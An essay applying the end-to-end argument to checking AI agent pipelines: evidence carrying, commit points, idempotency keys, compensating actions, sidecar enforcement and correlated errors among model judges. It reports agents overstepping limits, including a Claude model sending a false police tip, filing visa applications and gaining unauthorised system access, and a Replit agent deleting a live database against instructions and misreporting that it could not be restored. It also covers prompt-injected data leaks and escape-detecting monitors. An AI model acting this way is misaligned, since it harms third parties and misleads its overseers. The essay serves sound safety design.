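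Replay gives only statistical assurance. After an agent passes *n* independent tests, a verifier can be 99% confident that the agent would fail on at most 1 − 0.01<sup>1/*n*</sup> of similar inputs. This limit is 8.8% after 50 tests and 2.3% after 200. Models also differ greatly in how reproducible their outputs are. On a scale where 1 means the two outputs match exactly, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169.

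Zhou therefore recommends using reproducible models in the middle of a chain. Where that isn't possible, the designer should add a checkpoint after the unverifiable agent, such as a human review, a second execution, or secure hardware that certifies which program ran. The system's log should also record that the chain is only partly verifiable from that point on, so that later stages don't treat what they receive as fully verified.

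The theorem is about where a result came from, and a result can have a perfect history and still be wrong. If a summariser drops the word "unverified", a replay will drop it again and confirm that the summariser ran as declared. Conversely, a result from an unverifiable chain may be demonstrably right. Lean's kernel could accept the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem even with no record of which agent wrote which line. Chain verification matters most when the final check can't examine the result directly and must rely on its history.

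### Carrying the evidence to the final check

*Silence Is Endorsement* recommends that systems carry verification status as structured data, in a labelled field attached to the claim rather than in the wording of a sentence. Hu did not build such a system, and one of the study's tests shows that the format alone is not enough. Qwen2.5-7B preserved the status in 85% to 88% of its summaries when it was in a JSON field, compared with 20% to 25% when it was in ordinary prose. But Llama-3.1-8B preserved it in all of its summaries of prose and in only 10% of those made from JSON. A model that is free to rewrite the field can lose it, so an ordinary program should copy the field unchanged from each stage to the next, through to the final check.

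The check also needs the evidence behind the status. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured this by showing models the same recorded runs with and without some of the details. When models could see that the agent had delegated part of the task and what came back, but not how the subagent had done the work, about 31% of the verdicts that had been correct with the full record were wrong or missing. In those cases, models that judged directly mostly gave wrong verdicts. Models that first had to assess whether the evidence was sufficient more often declined to give one, which is safer if someone can then supply the missing evidence.

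Restoring the hidden details recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts across all conditions and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. A smaller test with two models shows how complete the evidence has to be:

| What the model received after a failed verdict | Lost verdicts recovered |
|---|---|
| The same incomplete record again | 22.5% to 33.1% |
| A list of the hidden actions, without their inputs and outputs | 34.0% to 53.9% |
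| The exact hidden record | 73.6% to 82.5% |

The first row suggests that some of the loss was ordinary variation between runs. The second row shows that a designer can't save much by sending the check a bare list of steps.

A check doesn't have to read the full record of a long task, which can be enormous. With delegation, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost between 31% and 96% of its correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark, when it had to assess the evidence but could not obtain more. It lost only 4% to 13% when it could request missing parts of the record. Some other models used this option much less effectively. In a second system, also called *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge sends its open questions to a separate component that inspects the live machine. The judge receives the evidence but not the search history, so a long search doesn't fill up its memory.

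*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version of such a check. One model works out the requirements from the original task and a description of the starting state. It doesn't receive the agent's account, so the agent can't reduce the goal to something easier, such as passing the tests that came with the task. Other models devise checks, run them and review the evidence. The system labels evidence "record" if it comes only from the log of tool calls, or "world" if a check on the delivered result established it. Ordinary code then sets the verdict, and a result supported only by the log stays unverified.

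An intermediate claim in this system can't have a better status than the weakest claim it depends on. The final result is an exception, because the system checks it directly against the task. A mistake in the agent's argument removes one reason to believe the result but doesn't prove it wrong. This design follows the end-to-end argument more closely than Zhou's approach, in which one unverifiable agent affects the status of everything after it.

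Sun and colleagues tested the system on 36 programming tasks, each with both successful and failed recorded runs. It ranked a successful run first in 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a method that used the same model but only read transcripts. Ties for first place also counted, which favours a system with a few possible verdicts over one with finely graded scores. In two of its six errors, the system approved a faulty run because it judged the run against the state the agent had left behind.

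When an agent could use the system while working, it solved 73 of 87 programming tasks, compared with 63 without it, but the work took about ten times as long. Part of the gain may have come from the extra computation, since Sun and colleagues did not give the unaided agent the same amount.

Carrying evidence takes much less time than examining it. In Zhou's tests, certificates and a tamper-evident log added less than 0.02% to the running time of a pipeline. A replay means running the model again, and a mathematical proof that the declared model produced the output takes about two minutes per interaction. Evidence can also contain information that the checker shouldn't see, such as a company's private tools. Zhou describes certificates that reveal only selected facts. Verifying one takes about 142 times as long as verifying an ordinary certificate, but still only 13.8 milliseconds.

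For the report on customer complaints, the final check would need the manager's question in its original words. Each figure should come with a list of the complaints behind it and a field showing whether anyone has confirmed their causes. A judge could then open twenty of the complaints behind the largest figure instead of reading thousands. It would still miss complaints the gathering agent never collected, so it should also get the total number of complaints directly from the firm's database.

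## When mistakes take effect before the final check

A final check can have a good reference and all the evidence it needs and still come too late. The file transfer program can rely on "check and retry" for two reasons. A damaged copy on B's disk harms no one, because nobody uses the copy until the program declares the transfer committed, and sending the file again does no harm beyond the time it takes. The declaration is the commit point, after which a result takes effect and nobody can withdraw it without consequences.

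An agent that sends a message, pays a bill or deletes data partway through a task breaks both conditions. Suppose the pipeline of ten stages, each of which adds an error 5% of the time, has a perfect final check and restarts until a run passes. Stage five ends by paying a supplier, and any error up to that point makes the payment wrong. To get 1,000 accepted results, the pipeline makes about 1,670 runs and so 1,670 payments. About 378 of these are wrong. Another 292 are correct but superfluous, because a later stage failed and the pipeline restarted and paid again. All 1,000 accepted results are right, but the firm has made 670 payments it shouldn't have.

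### A false tip and a deleted database

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several cases in which Claude models acted on real websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. On 18 July, Claude used the form to report seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

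The instructions had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts. A list of forbidden actions has the same weakness as a set of intermediate checks, because both require someone to think of every kind of error in advance.

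According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The recipient's filter was therefore the check that kept the tip from investigators. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". By then, a review of the records could explain what had happened but could not stop the tip from being sent.

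Claude models also filed 20 applications for US visas during tests, one in May and 19 in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the government had processed none of them when the problem was discovered. There may still be time to withdraw such a form, because the most serious consequences begin only when an official acts on it. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring.

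Reviews after the fact can take much longer than two months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January 2026 incident in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the incident because it left out the relevant set of transcripts, which Anthropic found only in August.

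In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent made by Replit. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions to change nothing without permission. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried a rollback anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

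The deletion turned out to be reversible, but only because the platform had kept the means to reverse it. The agent had wrongly said the deletion could not be undone, so a designer should find out whether an action is reversible from the system that stores the data.

### Holding effects back

The most direct remedy is to make sure that nothing takes effect until the check is finished. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a program that does this by sitting between an agent and its tools:

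1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a private copy. The agent sees the changed version and can carry on working with it.
2. When the agent sends a message or calls an outside service, Cordon puts the request in an outbox. It also records which earlier results the request depends on.
3. At the end of the task, Cordon checks all the waiting changes and requests together against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the system's rules.
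4. If they pass, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and releases the requests. If they fail, it discards both.

Checking all the actions together can reveal problems that checking each one separately would miss. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log, and drafts a message to the team. The agent needs to read the log and tell the team, but the message is unsafe if the summary includes the key or something derived from it. A check that covers only the last action may be unable to distinguish a safe message from an unsafe one.

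Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect when the agent ran without protection. Existing defences, such as permission rules and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 of them in time, detected another five only after the effect had happened, and missed the other 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one test, an agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder where it was allowed to delete files. A conventional sandbox, which restricts where a program can act, could have let the command through, but Cordon stopped it because it would delete too many files at once.

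This is strong evidence for checking before the commit point, but the test favoured Cordon in one respect. The workflows covered five kinds of risk, such as leaking secrets and deleting many files, all of which Cordon has rules for. None of the five involved an ordinary permitted action that the user didn't want, such as a payment of the wrong amount. Holding effects back gives a final check time to work, but someone still has to supply a check that can recognise the error.

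Cordon also can't hold back effects that don't pass through it. If a tool changes data by a route Cordon can't control, Cordon blocks the operation or records that it can't be rolled back. Other effects can't be delayed because the task depends on them. For example, an agent that needs a quote from a supplier has to send the request and get a reply before it can continue. The designer then has to divide the task into parts, each with its own commit point.

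### Two-phase commit

An agent that books a traveller's flight and hotel should make neither booking final until both companies can confirm. Saltzer and colleagues say that such applications need a *two-phase commit* protocol, which they call "a sophisticated end-to-end acknowledgement". It would work like this:

1. A coordinating program asks the airline and the hotel whether they can make the bookings.
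2. If the airline can, it sets the seat aside, stores the provisional booking so that it will survive a crash, and answers yes. The hotel does the same with the room. After answering yes, neither can back out on its own.
3. If both answer yes, the coordinator writes the decision to book in a permanent record. This is the commit point. If either answers no, or doesn't answer in time, the coordinator records a cancellation instead.
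4. The coordinator sends the decision to both companies, and repeats it until each confirms that it has acted.

Each answer comes from the program that does the work, unlike a delivery receipt. The protocol also doesn't need a reliable network. If a message gets lost, the coordinator sends it again, and a second order to confirm the same booking changes nothing. Saltzer and colleagues note that these protocols don't depend on the network to deliver every message, keep messages in order or discard duplicates, because failures elsewhere in the system can cause the same problems.

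Two-phase commit ensures that both bookings happen or neither does, but it doesn't check that they are the right ones. If the agent has chosen the wrong week, the airline and the hotel will both agree to it. The natural place for a final check is therefore between the second and third steps, when the dates and prices are known and the traveller hasn't yet committed to anything.

The protocol has two practical drawbacks. A company that has answered yes must hold the seat or room until it hears the decision, which may take a long time if the coordinator crashes. Every participant must also offer a provisional stage, but an ordinary web form often gives an agent only a "submit" button that commits immediately.

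### A payment that may already have gone through

Retrying an action can do harm even when the action was right the first time. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to pay a supplier £600 and gets no reply. The request may have been lost, the service may have crashed before paying, or the payment may have gone through but the reply was lost. The agent can't tell which happened. If it gives up, the bill may stay unpaid, and if it tries again, the firm may pay twice.

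The network handles the agent's second request as a new message, like the repeated login in the 1984 paper. The payment service can read the request but can't be sure it's a repeat, because two requests to pay the same supplier £600 might be two instalments. Which it is depends on the payer's intention, so the payer has to tell the service that the second request is a repeat.

Saltzer and colleagues also conclude that the network doesn't need its own mechanism for suppressing duplicates, because the application must be able to suppress the duplicates it creates itself and can use the same mechanism for any that the network creates. A common mechanism today is an *idempotency key*. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

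1. Before the first attempt, the payer creates an identifier for the intended payment and stores it.
2. The payer sends this identifier with every attempt.
3. The payment service stores the identifier together with the outcome of the payment.
4. If the same identifier arrives again, the service returns the stored outcome without paying.

AI agents make it easy to get the first step wrong. An agent that creates a new key for each attempt has no protection against paying twice. Restoring an agent to a checkpoint from before the payment also removes the protection, because its context then contains neither the key nor any sign that it has paid. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) mentions ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what an agent can retry after it is restored. The record has to be outside the part of the agent that gets restored.

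A similar problem arises when an orchestrator accidentally gives the same invoice to two agents. If each agent creates its own key, the service treats the requests as separate and pays both. Neither agent can tell that the other has the same invoice, so they can't recognise the duplicate, just as the network couldn't recognise a duplicate from a single agent. The orchestrator can, so it should create the key, for example from the invoice and instalment numbers.

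Keys prevent repeated payments but don't correct wrong ones. In the ten-stage pipeline, they would reduce the 1,670 payments to 1,000, one for each task. But each payment would come from the task's first run, and about 226 of the 1,000 would be wrong. If a later run sent the right amount with the same key, the service would return the old outcome or an error. Correcting the payment takes a refund and a new payment with its own key.

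Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing operations that are safe to repeat. "Set the customer's credit limit to £500" is safe, but "raise the credit limit by £100" isn't. SWALLOW, a storage system that the 1984 paper describes, names the object and its version in every write, so it can recognise a repeated write. A repeated request to read data only produces an extra reply, which the sender can ignore. SWALLOW's designers could therefore leave duplicate suppression out of the network. They also left out delivery receipts, which halved the number of messages.

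When an outside service has no such mechanism, the designer must risk either acting twice or not acting at all. Cordon resends a request that it may already have sent only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't go through. Otherwise, it records the available information and leaves the case for review or compensation.

### Compensating actions

If an effect can't wait for the final check, an agent may be able to compensate for it later. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a method for this in 1987, called a *saga*, for long-running database operations. Each step takes effect immediately and has a compensating action. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

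Several recent systems adapt this to AI agents. In SagaLLM, as *POLAR* (2026) describes it, the compensating actions are written when the system plans the work and run in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS has a separate "undo agent" that records the actions taken and reverses them. *POLAR* objects that nobody can audit the recovery path in these systems until after the agent has acted, when it may be too late to avoid a step that can't be reversed.

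A compensating action rarely restores everything. A refund may not cover the bank's fee, and a customer who receives an apology for a mistaken email still remembers the email. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context, which a program can always roll back by removing the latest part, and the outside world, which it can roll back only partly. Some actions have no compensating action, or only one that costs too much.

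Other people and programs may also have acted on the result in the meantime. If one agent orders stock and another sells it, cancelling the order leaves the second agent with a sale it can't fulfil. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this kind of interference as an open problem. It recommends deciding in advance which actions an agent can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group.

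Designers often lack the information to do this. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker label the tool as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* points out that these labels don't directly declare how to reverse an action, who may reverse it, what that would cost or how long it stays possible. The time limit matters most for a final check. If a shop accepts free cancellations for 24 hours, the commit point comes 24 hours after the order, so a check within that period is still in time.

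Software that can reverse actions is also scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined and found that even fewer systems could undo outside effects such as payments and deletions. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction as a task that either meets its conditions or has its effects rolled back or compensated, so that no invalid side effects remain. A task that includes an irreversible action can't satisfy this definition unless the check comes before the action.

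When an action can be either delayed or compensated for afterwards, the better choice depends on how often tasks fail. A pipeline that pays at stage five and corrects its mistakes afterwards would need 670 refunds for every 1,000 accepted results. Paying after the final check would require no refunds, but the supplier would wait a little longer. If only one run in a thousand failed, or the delay were expensive, paying early and asking for a refund after a failure could be better.

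### A safeguard or another end point?

One interpretation of these cases is that the end-to-end argument fails when actions are irreversible. Suppose the pipeline checks each payment just before making it and catches 80% of the wrong ones. The number of wrong payments for every 1,000 accepted results falls from 378 to 76. The final check was already perfect, so the argument implies that an intermediate check should only save work, but this one also prevents about 300 wrong payments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check of this kind that the company now uses in its tests. A classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person.

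The other interpretation is that each irreversible action is itself an end point. The supplier uses the payment, and the police might have used the tip, whatever happened to the rest of the task. The pipeline then has several results, and each needs a final check before it leaves. On this view the principle still holds, and the designer's mistake was to think that the pipeline had only one end point. Saltzer and colleagues similarly treat the storage system for recorded speech as the receiving end when they ask what should put packets in order and remove duplicates, although a person will listen to the recording later.

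This second interpretation could become empty, because anyone can explain away a counterexample by declaring another end point. To avoid that, a designer needs a test that identifies end points before the pipeline runs and its failures are known. The commit point provides this test. An action is an end point if someone outside the process can act on it and the process can't withdraw it without consequences.

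The two interpretations lead to different checks. A designer who sees the check as a safeguard on one step may give it only the information available at that step, such as the amount, the recipient and the agent's permissions. Most of Cordon's 45 workflows got past defences with this kind of partial view. A designer who treats the payment as an end point will ask what a final check on it needs, which includes the invoice itself and the manager's original instruction, since another agent's note that the payment is approved could be wrong. This approach takes more work for each action but is more likely to catch the error.

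Even a perfect check on each action would eliminate only the 378 wrong payments in the pipeline. It would leave the 292 superfluous ones, because each of those was correct when the agent made it. Likewise, a flight can be exactly what the traveller wanted until there turn out to be no hotel rooms. When the value of an action depends on stages that haven't run yet, the designer has to hold the action back, use two-phase commit, or accept that some actions will need compensation later.

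Suppose the firm that wants to know why customers complained also lets the sorting agent give refunds. The firm can redo the report, but it can't redo refunds it has already paid. The agent could instead prepare a list of refunds, with one key for each complaint, and the firm could pay them after someone has checked the list against the original complaints. If a complaint shows that a product is dangerous, the warning to other customers can't wait for the report, so it needs its own check against the original complaint before it goes out.

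## When the end point cannot be trusted

In the file transfer example, A's only evidence that the new copy is intact is the checksum that B reports. If B damaged the file on purpose and reported the checksum of the undamaged version, A would accept the transfer. In *The end-to-end argument and application design*, Clark and Blumenthal (2011) use this possibility to show that the 1984 paper assumes, without saying so, that the end points are reliable and trust each other. Clark was one of that paper's three authors.

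An end point may work against the check because its owner has other interests or because someone has manipulated it. It may also be unable to check properly, for example because it makes the same mistakes as the agents whose work it checks. A designer can have something else restrain an end point that works against the check, but replacing one incapable checker with another may not help at all.

### Programs that leak data

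Saltzer and colleagues already describe a job that an end point can't do. They first argue that an application should encrypt its own data. If the network encrypted it, the application would have to trust the network with the keys, and the data would be readable between the network and the receiving application. The application would still have to check that each message was authentic.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" (1984) also accepts network encryption as a guard against programs that deliberately send out information they should keep secret. Nobody can rely on such a program to encrypt its messages, so the network encrypts all traffic automatically. This encryption can be crude, with one key that every computer shares and that changes often. It stops outsiders from reading what the program sends, but the other computers on the network can still read it because they hold the same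 key. The paper calls this "a different requirement" from controlling which users may see which data, and says that neither network encryption nor encryption by the applications can fully meet both.

By 2001, misbehaving end points were an everyday problem. Blumenthal and Clark (2001), in *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, observe that the original examples assume end points "in willing cooperation", while Internet users faced spam, attacks and software that sent information about them to advertisers. Many companies had installed firewalls, which inspect traffic and block anything that looks dangerous. Earlier proposals for functions inside the network had usually aimed to help applications, but newer ones were as likely to aim to restrict them.

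Blumenthal and Clark didn't think every such restriction had to go into the network. A government could require browsers to keep track of taxable purchases, for instance. Some people would use altered browsers, and the government could decide whether to accept the lost tax. That approach is useless for listening to a suspected terrorist, because the suspect can encrypt the one conversation that matters. So the choice depends partly on how much evasion is tolerable. They added that if only the network can meet a requirement, an end-to-end argument "isn't appropriate in the first place".

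Moors suggests asking who is responsible for a function and whom that party can trust. The receiver of a file has good reason to check it, because any error will harm the receiver. But a sender on a crowded network has a reason not to slow down, because the congestion it adds mostly harms other users. TCP relies on senders to slow down voluntarily. Moors thinks this is naive on a commercial Internet and would make the network responsible for controlling congestion. Military buyers who want ordinary commercial computers face a similar problem, because they can't be sure the computers won't leak secrets. They often encrypt the links between the computers so that they don't have to prove the computers trustworthy.

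Clark and Blumenthal revise the principle to cover these cases and call the new version a "trust-to-trust argument". They imagine a person in St. Louis who wants to move a file from San Francisco to Boston. The two computers are the ends of the transfer, but the person has to decide whether to believe the checksums they report. Clark and Blumenthal would therefore place a function wherever the application can be "trusted to do its job in a reliable and trustworthy fashion", and let the people whose purposes it serves decide what to trust.

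Email was designed without any confirmation from the final recipient because operators are supposed to make each mail server very reliable. A volunteer in Africa had to use a server that often lost messages. When its users could no longer trust it, they added their own end-to-end check by numbering their messages in the subject line and confirming the numbers to each other by return email.

However, a check belongs at a point that is trusted and also has the knowledge that the 1984 argument requires. A mail server that everyone trusts can scan an attached contract for viruses, but it can't check the price in the contract because it has no information about what the parties agreed.

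### Limits outside the agent

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents. An agent with access to customer data may send too much of it to another agent or an outside service, either because it misjudges what is appropriate or because someone has planted misleading instructions in the material it reads. Many defences consist of telling or training the agent not to disclose certain things, so they depend on the same reasoning that may have gone wrong.

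Tran and colleagues propose giving each agent a "sidecar", a separate program that all its messages and requests must pass through:

1. The company sets its rules in a central system that the agents can't reach, and this system distributes them to the sidecars.
2. The sidecar intercepts each action before it takes effect.
3. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, such as whether the agent may contact a particular address at all.
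4. A second component judges cases that depend on context. Medical details may be appropriate for a health application, for example, but not for a restaurant booking.
5. The sidecar allows the action, removes part of the data, blocks the action or asks a person.

By default, an agent may not send a user's data anywhere. It needs a permission that names the destination, the type of data and the purpose.

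Tran and colleagues maintain that this design follows the end-to-end argument, although people usually cite that argument against putting functions in the network. A function belongs at an end point only if the end point can perform it completely, and an agent that others can manipulate can't reliably block its own leaks, because "the enforcer and the constrained party are the same". The sidecar sees everything the agent sends and, they say, does the whole job itself.

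Their conclusion is easier to accept if the company, not the agent, is the end point for a limit on customer data. The company set the limit, suffers if it fails and controls the sidecar. The agent is one of the parts in between, which nobody would expect to provide the guarantee.

Tran and colleagues' own list of limitations shows that something does remain to be done elsewhere. The component that judges context may rely on information from the agent, so someone who manipulates that information may get a forbidden disclosure approved. The company also loses control of the data once an outside service has it. Rules about destinations avoid the first problem, because the sidecar can check where a message is going without relying on the agent. The paper doesn't test its design, so we don't know how often the judgements about context would be right.

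### Checkers that repeat the worker's mistakes

A willing agent can still be a poor checker. In an example from *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, an agent preparing a contract review asks another to summarise the clauses about which party covers the other's losses. The second agent returns a fluent summary that doesn't reliably distinguish the two parties, and nothing in the exchange suggests a problem. The paper calls such an answer "confident-wrong" and treats it as the characteristic failure of agent networks.

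Majority voting worked on the Towers of Hanoi because the model's errors were rare and mostly unrelated. According to *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, voting helps little when agents have similar training data and prompts, because they tend to fail on the same inputs and most of them can be confidently wrong together.

A second checker catches fewer of the first checker's misses as their misses become more correlated. Suppose each of two checkers misses a share *m* of faulty results, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same results. Both checkers miss a faulty result with probability *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). Dividing by *m* gives the chance that the second checker misses a result that the first has missed, which is *m* + *ρ*(1 − *m*). This chance rises from *m* when the checkers are independent to 1 when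 *ρ* is 1, at which point the second checker adds nothing.

The paper offers no measurements of its own, but several other groups have measured shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

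Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models by marking some of their right answers as wrong. A final check that runs on the same model as the workers will probably be extremely prone to accepting the workers' wrong answers.

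*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models as judges. Each judge had to pick the better response in 400 pairs with a known right choice. The table gives each group's average accuracy and error correlation (*ρ*). It also shows how many judges with independent errors would provide as much information as the group's *n* judges, which is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

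| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, if one of them was wrong, the chance that another was also wrong was about 60%, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge in the group.

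Two judges could fail together because some questions are harder than others. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for this by measuring how hard each pair was for the small models. On the first set, the correlation among the six larger models hardly changed. They don't identify the cause of the remaining correlation. Choosing a checker from another company probably won't make its errors much more independent, since pairs of large models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between the Gemini models.

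In the ten-stage pipeline, one final check that misses 20% of faulty results leaves 11.8% of accepted results faulty. If a second, independent check with the same miss rate must also approve each result, the share falls to 2.6%. If the two checks' misses instead have a correlation of 0.56, like the judges' errors in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, it falls only to 8.0%. These figures assume that neither check rejects correct results.

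### More votes, or a different kind of check

Adding more checkers of the same kind soon stops helping. In the formula for equivalent judges, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/*ρ* as *n* grows. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, whose combined vote is about as steady as that of ten independent voters. A steady vote can still be wrong if a situation misleads most of the voters at once, however many voters there are.

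Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured this on checking tasks, such as deciding whether a program works or whether evidence supports a claim. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. When they asked the same model repeatedly, its votes were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three was hardly better than a single vote. Open models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. These correlations are for the underlying judgements that Li and Hai infer from the yes-or-no votes, so they aren't directly comparable with Hossain and colleagues' correlations.

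In Li and Hai's simplest model, each member of a committee is right with probability *p*, and every pair of members has the same correlation *ρ*. As the committee grows without limit, its error rate approaches Φ(−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)/√*ρ*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. With *p* = 0.8 and *ρ* = 0.6, the limit is about 14%. A single member is wrong 20% of the time, so adding members without limit removes less than a third of the errors. If the errors were independent, the rate would fall to zero.

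Choosing the number of approvals required according to the relative harm of a false acceptance and a false rejection reduced the expected loss by about 13% compared with simple majority voting. Also accounting for the correlations brought the reduction to about 16%.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which model that was.

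The results for mathematics are more encouraging. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had four models from different families answer the same problems. On 530 mathematics problems, they never all gave the same wrong answer. On 198 difficult science questions, they did so six times, though two of those were grading mistakes. In one of the real errors, all four models gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. They had learned the same convention, so comparing their answers didn't expose the mistake.

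Part of the difference probably comes from the form of the answer. Two judges who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question must agree, but a calculation can go wrong in many ways, and careless mistakes rarely produce the same number. A checker that works out its own answer before seeing the worker's may therefore give stronger evidence than one that only judges whether the worker's answer looks right. This doesn't help with shared misconceptions, or with tasks like writing a report, where two good answers can differ.

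Designers could also choose models by how differently they behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions in pairs. Two texts with similar patterns compress better together, so this measures how similarly two models produce text. After a correction for the mix of characters, the pairs that differed most had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that differed least. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost nothing. Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether choosing models this way makes a committee more reliable.

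A different kind of check may help more than another model. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) compares ways of correcting a majority vote over 16 answers, using 150 competition mathematics questions. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16, so no method of choosing among them could have found it. Running a program to work out the answer corrected more errors than it introduced at every level of agreement tested. Letting another model overrule the vote improved the results of some weaker models, but showed no clear advantage over using the more accurate model alone. When Ma and Zhang required near-complete agreement, answers changed on only a few questions, so the results provide little evidence about that case.

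### What only the end point knows

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes a software layer that records how reliable each agent has been, but leaves correctness to the end points. Ultimately these are the application and its human owners, because only they "hold the ground truth".

The layer includes attestation, in which an independent party tests an agent and signs a statement of the results. The paper recommends that this statement include a reproducible record of a public test, so that others can repeat the work and expose a dishonest tester. It calls attestation "an optimization, not a foundation", because a user who trusts no tester can still give the agent tasks with known answers and learn from the results. A corrupt tester then wastes the user's time, much as an unreliable network makes the file transfer program retry more often.

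End-to-end checking depends on a user who can recognise a right answer. A small firm may ask for a contract review because it has no lawyer. It knows what it wants to achieve, and it will bear the loss if the review is wrong, but it may not notice a misread clause until there is a dispute. If it has no outside opinion, it can't fall back on its own judgement, so attestation is more than an optimisation for that firm. The paper concedes that if nobody can easily repeat the test, the user has to trust the tester's authority again.

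Clark and Blumenthal describe the same difficulty with Internet services. In an assessment of one proposed design, the Internet Architecture Board wanted users to be able to detect when an intermediate service had behaved inappropriately. Clark and Blumenthal reply that most users lack the skills to verify what a program does, whether it runs on a server or on their own machine. Users instead choose a program because it seems suitable and trustworthy. Similarly, the end point of an agent pipeline can have someone more competent examine a result, but it still has to specify what to check, because nobody else knows what was wanted.

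### Verifying a result and enforcing a limit

Verifying a result means finding out whether it is what the user asked for, whereas enforcing a limit means preventing an agent from doing certain things, whatever result it produces. An agent could write a flawless report on customer complaints but send the customers' addresses to a stranger while working on it. The report would rightly pass the final check, but the firm would still have a serious problem.

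Verification needs the end points' knowledge and help, so the 1984 argument applies to it. Enforcing some limits takes much less knowledge. A rule that customer addresses must stay inside the firm's own systems is the same for every report, so a program can enforce it without knowing what the manager asked. Enforcement must not depend on the agent's help, because the rule matters most when the agent isn't cooperating. The program also has to check every action before it takes effect, while a report can be verified with a single check at the end.

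This resolves much of the disagreement. The network encryption of 1984, the firewalls of 2001 and the fixed rules in a sidecar all enforce limits, so they don't count against the claim that end points must verify results. Blumenthal and Clark would say that the end-to-end argument doesn't apply to such limits, while Tran and colleagues say that it supports them. Both views lead to a control outside the agent when the agent can't reliably keep a rule. The sidecar still can't take over the final check, because it can ensure that the agent contacts only the firm's database, but not that the agent counts the right complaints.

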